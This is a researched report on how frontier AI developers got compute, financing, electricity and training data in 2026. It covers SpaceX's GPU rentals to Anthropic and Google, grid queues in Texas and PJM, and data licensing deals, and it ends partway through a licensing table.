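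Anthropic's main protection is its software for moving work between different chips and clouds. If Google raised its prices or delivered late, Anthropic could move some of the affected work to Trainium or Nvidia chips, which gives Google a reason to treat it well. This protection is limited because other suppliers would need to have spare machines, and Anthropic would still have to pay Google the minimum in their contract unless Google had seriously breached it.

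Anthropic Direct, the company's program of leased data centers, offers more independence. The leases total $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest, and Anthropic expects the program to grow as a share of its compute spending. Anthropic will still depend on others for chips, though, and some of the same companies may be involved in the program. Google, for example, guarantees part of the rent on other data centers built for Anthropic.

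The suppliers also finance Anthropic. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) describes up to $20 billion in further funding from Google, some of which Google can delay if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Google could therefore hold back money when Anthropic's sales were weak and Anthropic still owed the minimum payments. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute-capacity milestones.

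### The SpaceX rentals

SpaceX and Anthropic expanded their agreement over Colossus 1 several times in 2026. Two weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, SpaceX disclosed the price in its prospectus. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity.

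By June 12 the agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs at both Colossus sites. After the first three months, either company could end it by giving 90 days' notice. Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

Google became the second customer on June 5. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, or about $30 billion in total, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with processors and memory. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) described it as SpaceX's second such agreement with an AI competitor within weeks. The Next Web reported that Google called it "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses.

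Anthropic and SpaceX then amended their agreements, and by October Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion, with terms running into 2029. Anthropic expected to reach the full price of $3.1 billion a month in December. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the companies can first give notice on one agreement in January 2027 and leave it by early April, and can give notice on the other in March and leave by the end of May.

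The firm commitment is therefore much smaller than $120.5 billion. At the full price, Anthropic would pay roughly $12 billion to $19 billion between the start of December and the earliest exit dates. The rest depends on both companies choosing to continue.

Averaged over every hour of the month, Google's price is about $11.50 per GPU-hour and Anthropic's original price was about $5.30. Part of the gap is because Colossus 1 has many older GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google's rental is equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which would make its price about $4.50 per H100-hour. Anthropic's price was about $3.10 per H100-hour if its GPUs at Colossus II were as powerful as Google's. Google may have paid more because it signed later and for machines it would receive months afterward, or because its package included more equipment besides GPUs.

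One unnamed buyer of compute accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites a Bloomberg report that the buyer is Anthropic, which had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's biggest customer. SpaceX's AI unit also made its first profit that quarter.

### Why supply a competitor?

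A company with spare machines has to compare the rent with what it would gain by refusing. Call its profit from the rental R and its profit from the next-best use of the machines V. Let D be the profit it would lose because the competitor gets stronger, and p the chance that the competitor would find equivalent capacity elsewhere. Refusing pays only if

V + (1 − p)·D > R

Suppose, hypothetically, that an owner can earn $100 million a month by renting its machines to a competitor or $70 million by renting them to another customer, and that a stronger competitor would cost it $50 million a month. If the competitor has an 80% chance of finding other machines, refusing has only a 20% chance of preventing that loss, so refusing is worth 70 + (20% × 50) = $80 million and the owner should rent. If the competitor's chance is only 20%, refusing is worth 70 + (80% × 50) = $110 million and the owner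 should refuse.

A shortage gives an owner of machines more reason to refuse to rent to a competitor, because other customers are waiting and the competitor has fewer alternatives. But a shortage also raises the rent the competitor will pay. If the competitor would gain more from the machines than the owner would lose by renting them out, some price would leave both better off. The risk of refusal is greatest when the two sell nearly the same product to the same customers, because much of the competitor's gain would then come from the owner's lost sales or go to customers as lower prices.

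SpaceX had good reasons to rent out Colossus 1. It was struggling to use the site together with its other sites, so V was low unless it found another customer. Grok also had less business to lose than Gemini or ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) calculated that the first two contracts could bring in $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. But if Grok became much more successful, SpaceX might have less reason to rent and could end Anthropic's contract with 90 days' notice.

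For Google the decision is harder to explain with rent alone, since Gemini and Claude compete for many of the same business customers. Google owns part of Anthropic, however, and so shares in its profits. It also sells Claude through its cloud, and large orders for TPUs help pay for developing the next version. Google has gone on expanding Anthropic's capacity while renting GPUs from SpaceX for its own products, so it has evidently not kept every available chip for itself. (The two kinds of chip are not perfect substitutes, so this doesn't mean that each TPU sold to Anthropic forced Google to rent a GPU.)

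The same reasoning applies to Oracle, which doesn't train a frontier model. It has almost no competing AI business to protect, so it gains little by refusing OpenAI. All of the roughly $300 billion in contracts that AIStockWire attributes to Oracle comes from OpenAI. A developer worried about being refused would do well to buy from companies like Oracle, if those companies can build enough capacity.

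### The case for intervention

Critics of the cloud partnerships argue that a company controlling an essential input can weaken competitors without making a better product. It can refuse to sell, charge more, deliver late or offer worse machines. A refusal is easy to see, but a supplier may do similar harm without breaking any contract if it gives its own researchers the newest chips three months early.

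In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Using internal documents, the staff found that the agreements gave the cloud companies rights to consultation, some control and, in some cases, exclusivity. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute and engineers, make it harder for the developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that others lacked. The report was a study and didn't find that anyone had broken the law.

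The usual reply is that cloud companies profit from selling to everyone. A supplier with a valuable input can collect much of that value through the price, so it doesn't need to take over its customers' business. Refusing to serve a competitor loses the rent and may also make other customers worry that they will be next.

This reply is persuasive for ordinary capacity but less so for a very large customer during a shortage. A supplier can't always charge the full value of its capacity, especially under a long contract signed before prices rose. It may also expect AI models to become a much bigger business than renting machines, in which case it could accept a loss on rentals now to keep a competitor from getting ahead.

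American law offers limited help to a developer that a cloud company refuses to serve. Under the "essential facilities" doctrine, lower courts have asked whether a monopolist controls the facility, whether a competitor could reasonably duplicate it, and whether the monopolist refused access that it could practically have given. The Supreme Court said in 2004 that it had never recognized the doctrine. Also, no single cloud company looks like a monopolist, since Anthropic buys from at least half a dozen suppliers. The doctrine is poorly suited to a shortage in which developers could do without any one supplier but there isn't enough total capacity.

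So far the evidence favors the reply. No large cloud company is publicly known to have refused a frontier developer in 2026 to protect its own models, and three of the largest have signed contracts worth billions of dollars with Anthropic. Favoritism in delivery dates or chip quality would be much harder for outsiders to detect than a refusal. The contracts are also little evidence of how suppliers treat smaller developers, which can't offer them $100 billion.

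### What rental prices show

Rental prices are some of the best evidence that compute became scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many people in the industry had expected the H100 to get cheaper as Nvidia delivered its faster Blackwell chips, but some customers were renewing at the price they had first paid two or three years earlier.

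When SemiAnalysis tried to find just 64 H100 or H200 GPUs, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

Price indexes still disagree, mainly because they measure different things. A provider's list price for immediate rental may stay the same for months while its machines fill up. If the price stayed at $3 an hour while the share of machines in use rose from 60% to 100%, an index of list prices would show no change, even though a new customer could no longer rent anything. The index would rise only when the provider raised its price, after the shortage had begun.

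Spot prices change with available capacity. SemiAnalysis reported customers competing to pay $14 an hour for Blackwell B200s on Amazon's spot market. That price shows how desperate some buyers were, but it isn't what a large developer pays for most of its chips. Comparing it with the price of an H100 contract would also mix the effect of urgency with the effect of a much better chip.

Contract prices are closer to what most renters pay, but companies negotiate them privately. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks the results against actual deals. It also arranges rentals and sells detailed price data, so it has a commercial interest in the market. Its public index covers only one chip and one contract length, which makes it consistent over time but less informative about the four- and five-year deals that OpenAI and Anthropic prefer.

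Demand only partly explains the price increase. Memory became much more expensive in early 2026, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. This led some cloud companies to delay or cancel new data centers, which reduced the supply of GPUs for rent. The shortage of chip components therefore affected rental prices before those data centers would have opened.

Large developers also leave fewer chips for smaller renters when they renew their own contracts, even if the two never bid for the same machine. SemiAnalysis reported such renewals for H100 and H200 clusters that would otherwise have returned to the market. Start-ups responded by signing longer contracts and sometimes paying more than 20% in advance. A start-up that can't pay in advance may lose access even if it could afford the hourly price.

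### Is money the real limit?

If developers could borrow freely, they could pay for as many chips as factories could make. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Anthropic announced the expansion in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion.

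About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay the lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, so they always have equipment they can sell if Anthropic stops paying.

The loans fall into three groups, or tranches.

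| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers remaining losses on the first two tranches, reportedly up to $29 billion. Tranche B lenders are repaid last. The difference between A2's 5.75% rate and tranche B's 8.5% would come to $660 million a year on the A2 loan. Broadcom's promise saves at most that much on A2, since part of the difference comes from A2 being repaid before tranche B.

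The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and make available to Anthropic. Google supports part of Fluidstack's rent. Even so, the lenders for one site, Lake Mariner in New York, charge 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks they are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

Lenders were willing to support a fast-growing developer in these deals, but larger companies guaranteed most of the money. Broadcom and Google offer such guarantees because they profit from selling more TPUs. A developer might not get the same terms if its chip supplier has less cash or considers the developer a worse bet.

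Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for chip rent, which lets Anthropic add chips before it has the cash to pay for them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a billion dollars of deferred rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

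Lending conditions worsened after Epoch AI published its study in August. Wallstreetcn's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026) reported that all four high-yield data center bonds issued since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. Three large banks had become more cautious, though no major deal had been withdrawn. The yield on bonds CoreWeave issued in June at 9.675% reached about 15% in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

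By November, some banks were reluctant to finance more AI projects even with guarantees from leading technology companies, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). This is a more serious problem for Epoch AI's conclusion than higher interest rates, because guarantees made most of Anthropic's financing possible.

The shortage of money affects some companies more than others. Strategists at Morgan Stanley expected the four biggest hyperscalers to keep to their investment plans while companies with lower credit ratings might have to cut back, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026). Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. He was promoting SpaceX as a safer choice, but CoreWeave's bond prices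 support part of his claim.

A lack of capital was therefore probably limiting some smaller cloud companies by late 2026, but not Google or Amazon, and it was unlikely to limit Anthropic over the next year. It could still affect Anthropic and OpenAI through their suppliers. If independent cloud companies can't borrow enough to finish their data centers, developers will have to rent more from the hyperscalers and SpaceX, most of which have competing models.

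## Electricity and data center sites

A developer with money and chips still needs a building with enough electricity to run the chips. Data centers compete for the same electricity only if they are in the same region, because power lines have limited capacity and many grids have only weak links to their neighbors.

Most of Texas has its own grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages, so if a factory near Dallas closes, the power it used is almost no help to a developer in Ohio. Ohio's grid operator is PJM, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Power moves more easily within PJM, but a transmission line or substation at capacity can still leave one town short of power while another has plenty.

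The equipment that makes and delivers electricity has a much wider market than electricity itself. A gas turbine drives a generator, and a transformer changes the voltage so that power can travel long distances or enter a building safely. Manufacturers can ship both almost anywhere, so two developers on separate grids may have an overlap of 0 in electricity and close to 1 in turbines.

### From land to a working connection

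A large data center usually goes through six steps to get power from the grid. The times below are rough, and some steps can happen at the same time.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The builder buys or reserves a site near a strong power line | Weeks to months |
| Permits | Officials review zoning, water use and air pollution | Months to more than a year |
| Grid study | The grid operator tests whether its system can carry the load | About nine months in Texas's current round |
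| Connection agreement | The builder puts up money and proves that it controls the site | Weeks to months |
| Substation and lines | The utility and builder install transformers and any new lines | Often two years or more |
| Backup | The builder installs generators and batteries | Usually during construction |

Developers can delay each other's data centers while their grid connections are being studied. Texas used to study large projects one at a time, and ERCOT (2026) found that each new request could invalidate the studies of projects further along. Repeating the studies delayed those projects, so a developer's request could slow down a competitor's data center without the developer using any power.

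In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a process for studying all eligible projects of 75 megawatts or more as a group. If the lines in one area could carry another 600 megawatts and two developers each wanted 500, ERCOT could give both part of what they asked for or make one wait for a later group. Applicants to the first group, known as Batch Zero, had to submit their studies by July 10. ERCOT planned to tell them in spring 2027 how much power they could have and to publish a final plan in fall 2027 for new lines, which would be built later.

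Politics has added to the delay. On August 3 the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process. No more data centers can advance until the audit is complete (Gibson Dunn, *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*, 2026). ERCOT hoped to finish by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). The audit holds back the first 300 of about 1,800 waiting projects until the middle of the month (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*).

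Grid operators also worry about data centers that disconnect suddenly. Many data centers switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and if several do this at once, the grid has too much generation. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that four groups of large users in Texas could together drop more than 3.2 gigawatts this way. ERCOT wants builders to test how their equipment behaves and submit detailed models, which adds another requirement before they can connect.

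### Which developers share a grid

Epoch AI identifies large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and other public records (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Its dataset covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*), so it misses many sites. The table combines this dataset with company announcements and includes some sites that are under construction or only planned.

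| Grid | Main sites |
|---|---|
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | OpenAI: Abilene, Milam County and Shackelford County. Microsoft: Abilene. Anthropic: Barber Lake |
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest) | Anthropic: New Carlisle, Indiana. Meta: Prometheus, Ohio. Google: New Albany, Ohio. OpenAI: Lordstown, Ohio |
| MISO (upper Midwest to Louisiana) | Microsoft: Fairwater Wisconsin. OpenAI: a site in Wisconsin. Meta: Hyperion, Louisiana. Anthropic: River Bend, Louisiana |
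| Tennessee Valley Authority | SpaceXAI: Colossus 1 and II, with capacity rented to Anthropic and Google |
| Other US grids | OpenAI: New Mexico. Microsoft: Fairwater Atlanta. Anthropic: Lake Mariner, New York |

The largest sites are mostly far apart. Epoch AI (2026) ranks data centers by the power their computing equipment should draw when construction ends in 2027 or 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin comes first with 2,263 megawatts, followed by New Carlisle with 1,925, OpenAI's New Mexico site with 1,750, Meta's Hyperion with 1,632 and Colossus II with 1,531. Of these five, only Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion share a grid, MISO. It can move only limited power between its northern and southern halves, so demand in Wisconsin has little effect on Louisiana, where Hyperion is.

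Developers overlap more in Ohio and Texas. Google's and Meta's campuses in New Albany, Ohio, are across the street from each other (Data Center Richness, *Data Centers 2026*). SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's sites around nearby Columbus have more than a gigawatt of capacity, about half of it for AI. Meta's Prometheus was due to grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Both companies need the same local power lines, and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws on the same wider grid.

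OpenAI has the largest known presence in Texas. Lockwood lists OpenAI sites in Shackelford and Milam counties as well as Abilene. Epoch AI's *Data centers* counts 15 large AI sites in the state, compared with seven each in Ohio and Virginia, which are both in PJM. Not all of these sites serve frontier developers.

Developers can share a grid without taking much power from each other. A gigawatt of computing equipment needs perhaps 1.3 gigawatts including cooling, which is less than 1% of the supply PJM has secured for 2028–29. If supply were fixed and everyone responded equally to price, a developer with a site that size would give up less than 0.01 megawatts for each extra megawatt a competitor obtained. Households, factories and other businesses would give up almost all the rest.

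A proposed PJM rule could make competition between data centers much stronger. It would let new large users connect without bringing their own new power supply, but PJM could cut their power first in a shortage. Suppose these users need 13 gigawatts in total and one developer accounts for 1.3 gigawatts. If PJM cut each user's power in proportion to its demand, that developer would lose 0.1 megawatts for every megawatt of shortage, more than ten times as much as in the first example.

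### What happened at Abilene

In March 2026 OpenAI gave up a site that another developer then took. OpenAI and its cloud partner Oracle had been negotiating to lease a large expansion of their campus in Abilene, Texas, from Crusoe, the company building it. The talks failed after long discussions about financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026).

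Meta then considered leasing the expansion, and Nvidia helped with the talks. Nvidia also reportedly gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit, according to Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns*. But three weeks later, Crusoe announced that it would build two data centers on the land for Microsoft. OpenAI kept its original eight buildings, two of which were already complete (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*).

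OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said the company had chosen to put the additional capacity elsewhere and had more than half a dozen other US sites in development. He had an incentive to present a failed negotiation as a choice, but OpenAI does seem to have had alternatives. It gave up an option on future space, and Insurance Journal (2026) describes its plans to lease that space as tentative. Meta may have lost more than OpenAI, because Meta was still considering the site shortly before Microsoft got it. It isn't clear whether Microsoft outbid Meta or Meta lost interest.

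w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026) puts the capacity of Microsoft's expansion at about 900 megawatts, and Crusoe plans a gas plant of the same size beside the buildings to power them. OpenAI's part of the campus has a 350-megawatt gas plant, but Oracle has described it as a backup and takes most of its power from the grid. If Microsoft's plant runs most of the time, the two companies will compete less for electricity than would be expected from their sharing a site.

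Abilene began as a cryptocurrency mining project, and TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which are developing sites for Anthropic, all started in Bitcoin mining. Miners need large, cheap power connections, and AI companies can pay much more for them. In these cases, frontier developers are taking power from another industry instead of from each other.

### How tight power is in late 2026

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. In its July 2026 auction for the year beginning in June 2028, the price reached the legal limit of $325 per megawatt per day, but PJM still secured 6,831 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard (PJM, 2026). The previous auction fell about 6,500 megawatts short, and the region as a whole had never had a shortfall before that.

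Only 525 megawatts of the new supply came from new plants or upgrades to old ones. Anthropic's New Carlisle site alone should need more than four times that at full size, including cooling. PJM still expects a reserve of 14.7% above forecast peak demand, so the shortfall doesn't make blackouts certain, but it leaves less room for accidents and bad weather.

The price was $28.92 as recently as the 2024–25 delivery year. PJM's market monitor attributes 46.2% of the increase in costs over the last four auctions to data centers, according to R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Fridays*. Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the July auction, including $6.2 billion for data centers that didn't exist yet, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*. PJM has to buy power for the demand it expects, so a planned data center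 can raise everyone's bills before it uses any electricity.

R Street, a free-market think tank, blames the price cap for much of the shortage, arguing that higher prices would encourage companies to build more plants. That is probably right over a decade. Over the next year or two, a higher price would add little supply because new plants need permits, grid connections and turbines, so it would mostly give more money to existing plants.

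PJM also plans a special purchase of new supply. In October, PJM (2026) announced that it hopes to open bidding in March 2027, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price limit of $555 per megawatt per day. Large new users would pay much of the cost.

The purchase may be small. Utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need only 630 megawatts instead of 6,800 (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM executives had already warned that the forecasts had become irrational (Energy Connects, *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*). But when PJM cut an earlier forecast, Jefferies attributed the change to delays, not weaker demand, according to Utility Dive. If delays also explain the latest cuts, the shortage will just come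 later.

Texas has no comparable capacity auction, so most of the evidence comes from its connection queue. By June 2026, large users had asked ERCOT for more than 438 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record demand. Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centers. By August, the total had reached about 474 gigawatts.

Most of these projects may never happen. Data Center Frontier gives a breakdown of the 445.8 gigawatts in the queue in April.

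| Status in April 2026 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Had submitted no studies to ERCOT | 321.0 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Had met the planning requirements | 22.0 |
| Had approval but were not operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |

Many requests in ERCOT's queue appear to be duplicates from hyperscalers comparing several sites for one data center, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Official forecasts based on the queue imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years. ERCOT itself says these forecasts are wrong, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026).

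Even the serious requests are large for a grid whose record demand is 85.5 gigawatts. The utility AEP Texas alone has signed contracts for 41 gigawatts of new demand by 2030, though not all of it will arrive on time.

Connection queues are a problem in other countries too. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting worldwide, a total that also includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries, according to *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA says electricity use rose by 50% at AI-focused data centers in 2025, compared with 17% at all data centers and 3% worldwide. It expects data centers' total use to double by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. In November 2026 the IEA again projected a doubling and named grid delays and shortages of power equipment among the limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable.

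Gas turbines and transformers are both in short supply. Orders for gas turbines to power data centers rose by 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. In Texas, companies withdrew about 35% of the gas projects that had sought help from a state fund, partly because of turbine shortages. These withdrawals are stronger evidence of a shortage than a large backlog of orders would be.

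### What a power premium adds to the cost of AI

Electricity is only a small part of the cost of AI compute. The debt behind Anthropic's expansion, about $45 billion per gigawatt, gives a rough idea of the other costs. Its data centers needed about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt of computing equipment, according to figures from Epoch AI, and lenders committed another $34.5 billion for slightly more than a gigawatt of TPUs. The full cost is probably higher, because owners usually put in some of their own money.

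If the chips last five years and the buildings last 15, the yearly cost is about $7.6 billion before interest, staff and electricity. Drawing 1.3 gigawatts all year uses about 11.4 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs $570 million, which brings the total to about $8.2 billion. Paying a premium for power would raise that total as follows.

| Change | Extra cost per year | Increase in total cost |
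|---|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles to $100 | $570 million | 7% |
| PJM capacity price rises from $28.92 to $325 | $140 million | 1.7% |
| PJM capacity price rises from $325 to $555 | $109 million | 1.3% |

Delay can be much more expensive than higher electricity prices. If the chips have arrived but the building has no power, each idle month wastes about $575 million of the chips' value, assuming they last five years. The developer would be better off paying double for electricity for almost a year than waiting one more month. It would lose less if it could postpone the chip order.

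Land with an approved connection is worth far more than bare land, mainly because the connection saves months or years. Epoch AI notes that a powered site comes with permits, completed grid studies, equipment and builders ready to start, so an empty field can't simply replace it. The Abilene campus covers about 1,000 acres. At an assumed $20,000 an acre, that much bare land would cost $20 million, about the cost of leaving a gigawatt of TPUs idle for a day.

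### Ways around the grid

A developer that can't quickly get enough grid power has several alternatives. These examples are for a data center with a gigawatt of computing equipment. The costs are illustrative, with the price of new plants and batteries spread over 15 years.

| Alternative | Assumption | Extra cost per year | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas | Plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt | $220 million, plus any extra fuel cost | Avoids the wait for lines but adds one for turbines |
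| Batteries | Four hours of storage at $250 per kilowatt-hour | $90 million | Often quicker than a new gas plant |
| Accepting cuts | No power for 100 hours a year | $90 million in lost computing | May allow connection before new lines are ready |
| Building abroad | Electricity costs twice as much | $570 million | Depends on the country |
| Several smaller sites | Training is 5% less efficient | $410 million | Work can proceed at all the sites at once |

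Gas is the most common way to avoid the grid at the largest sites. The biggest data centers proposed in the first half of 2026 would generate all their own power, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants could supply data centers worldwide with 15 to 27 gigawatts. A data center with no grid connection needs spare turbines in case one breaks down, so it will cost more than the example suggests. Smaller turbines and engines may arrive sooner but usually use more fuel per unit of electricity.

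Developers can sometimes use both gas and the grid. In Texas, a data center that builds its own generation can subtract that generation from the grid capacity it needs, which makes approval easier.

Batteries can power a data center through a few hours of high demand, and the grid can supply it the rest of the time. But batteries don't produce electricity, so they can't power it through a week of cold weather on their own.

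Accepting occasional cuts in power may be the cheapest option, because grids have spare capacity for most of the year. Texas will let some large users connect before all the necessary lines are ready if ERCOT can automatically reduce their power when local lines are full. PJM has made a similar proposal, which Utility Dive reports would apply to data centers that open after June 1, 2027. The IEA says more flexible connections and better use of existing lines could let grids worldwide accept up to 1,600 gigawatts of waiting projects.

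A developer can handle a power cut by saving a training run and restarting it later, or by sending customers' requests to another data center. The second option requires spare capacity elsewhere, which was scarce in 2026. A developer also can't predict exactly how many hours it will lose, so lenders may dislike a grid connection that allows unlimited cuts.

More companies now plan to build outside North America. The region's share of the power in new proposals for giant data centers fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. But few countries could host tens of gigawatts. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 gigawatts would be about 5% of average demand on the US grid and 2.5% in China. Developers building abroad also have to consider export controls, the security of their models and the distance to their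 customers.

A developer can draw power from several grids by using several smaller sites. Anthropic is doing this through Fluidstack, which has five sites for it ranging from 168 to 430 megawatts. The smaller sites don't look especially expensive. The 168-megawatt site needed about $7.7 million of debt per megawatt, compared with $13.3 million for the 430-megawatt site, although differences in who pays for what could explain the gap.

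Separate sites suit inference better than training, and SpaceXAI had trouble linking its own campuses. Linking campuses is possible, as Google does in Ohio and around Omaha, Nebraska, but it requires fast networks and software that can tolerate delays.

### Long-term power contracts

Developers and cloud companies can also contract directly with power plant owners. The buyer typically commits to buying a plant's output at agreed prices for ten years or more, which helps the owner borrow money to build the plant. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate renewable power contracts in 2025, according to Modern Power Systems, and they are increasingly interested in nuclear power.

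A contract to buy power from an existing nuclear station can leave less for other buyers, including rival AI developers, while a contract that pays for a new plant adds to supply. Neither guarantees that a data center can connect to the grid, because the local lines may still be full.

PJM began helping large users and power suppliers find each other in June 2026, and it will buy less in its special purchase if they sign enough contracts with each other. The newsletter Electron Economics argues that the companies with the most money will arrange their own new supply, while everyone else will pay for what PJM buys later. That would favor hyperscalers and developers with strong financial backing over smaller companies, even though they all share a grid.

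### Is power the main limit?

Data centers are growing much faster than grids, which supports the view that power is the main limit on AI. The record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. A new power plant can wait years to connect to the grid. PJM's shortfalls suggest that even a very large grid is struggling. If data centers keep outgrowing grids, each generation will be harder to power than the last.

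The opposing view is that developers can solve the problem by spending more. Doubling the price of electricity raises the cost of AI compute by only about 7%, and most of the alternatives would raise it by less. OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, which would be surprising if it couldn't find powered sites elsewhere. TSMC's managers also said in January 2026 that wafers, not electricity, were the main limit on AI.

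In 2026, at least in the United States, shortages of chips and their components seem to have limited the largest developers' total AI compute more than shortages of power. Power shortages have delayed particular sites and pushed developers toward gas. If chip production catches up, power could become the main limit within a few years, because new transmission lines and power plants take so long to build.

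Money also helps less when every developer tries the same solution. A developer can pay a turbine maker extra for earlier delivery, but if the factory is already full, another buyer has to wait longer. That buyer might be a competitor building in another state or a utility on another continent. Turbine makers can expand, but they have reason to be cautious while so much of the demand comes from data centers that may never be built.

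## Training data, licenses and data suppliers

Training data can be copied, so a developer usually lacks it only when copying would be illegal, the owner licenses it only to others, or a competitor keeps it secret. These barriers are more common for some kinds of data than for others.

| Kind of data | Example | What can keep a developer from getting it | How far developers share it |
|---|---|---|---|
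| Public web text | Wikipedia, open web pages | Copyright law, sites that block copying | Almost completely |
| Licensed archives | News articles, Reddit posts | A refusal or a high price | Often |
| Users' data | Chatbot conversations, records of coding sessions | Secrecy, promises of privacy | Hardly at all |
| Data made to order | Experts' answers, practice tasks for models | Contracts, a shortage of experts | Same suppliers, but usually not the same data |

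### Public web text

Developers collect public text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of usable human writing was about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can all train on the same text, so one can use the whole stock without leaving less for the others.

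Some sites have become harder to copy. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* reports that Reddit and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced in 2023 that they would protect their data from AI crawlers while they sought licensing deals. These blocks favor developers that copied the sites earlier. Getting around them is legally risky. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that a judge found it plausible that Perplexity, an AI search company, had conspired to bypass access controls and obtain Reddit's material through other companies' scrapers. The judge let the case continue but hasn't decided it.

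Developers sometimes pay even for text that is free. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity pay the Wikimedia Foundation for fast, convenient delivery of Wikipedia's articles. A developer that doesn't pay loses little, because anyone may copy the articles.

### Who licenses archives to whom

Content owners and AI companies had made 91 public licensing deals by June 2026, 24 of them with OpenAI, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). The newsletter quotes a former Meta dealmaker who thinks there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one.

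The table shows some of the best-known deals. Prices come from press reports, and a dash means that no price is public.

| Licensor | Developer | Date | Reported price | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250M for five years | No |
| News Corp | Meta | 2026 | Up to $50M a year | No |
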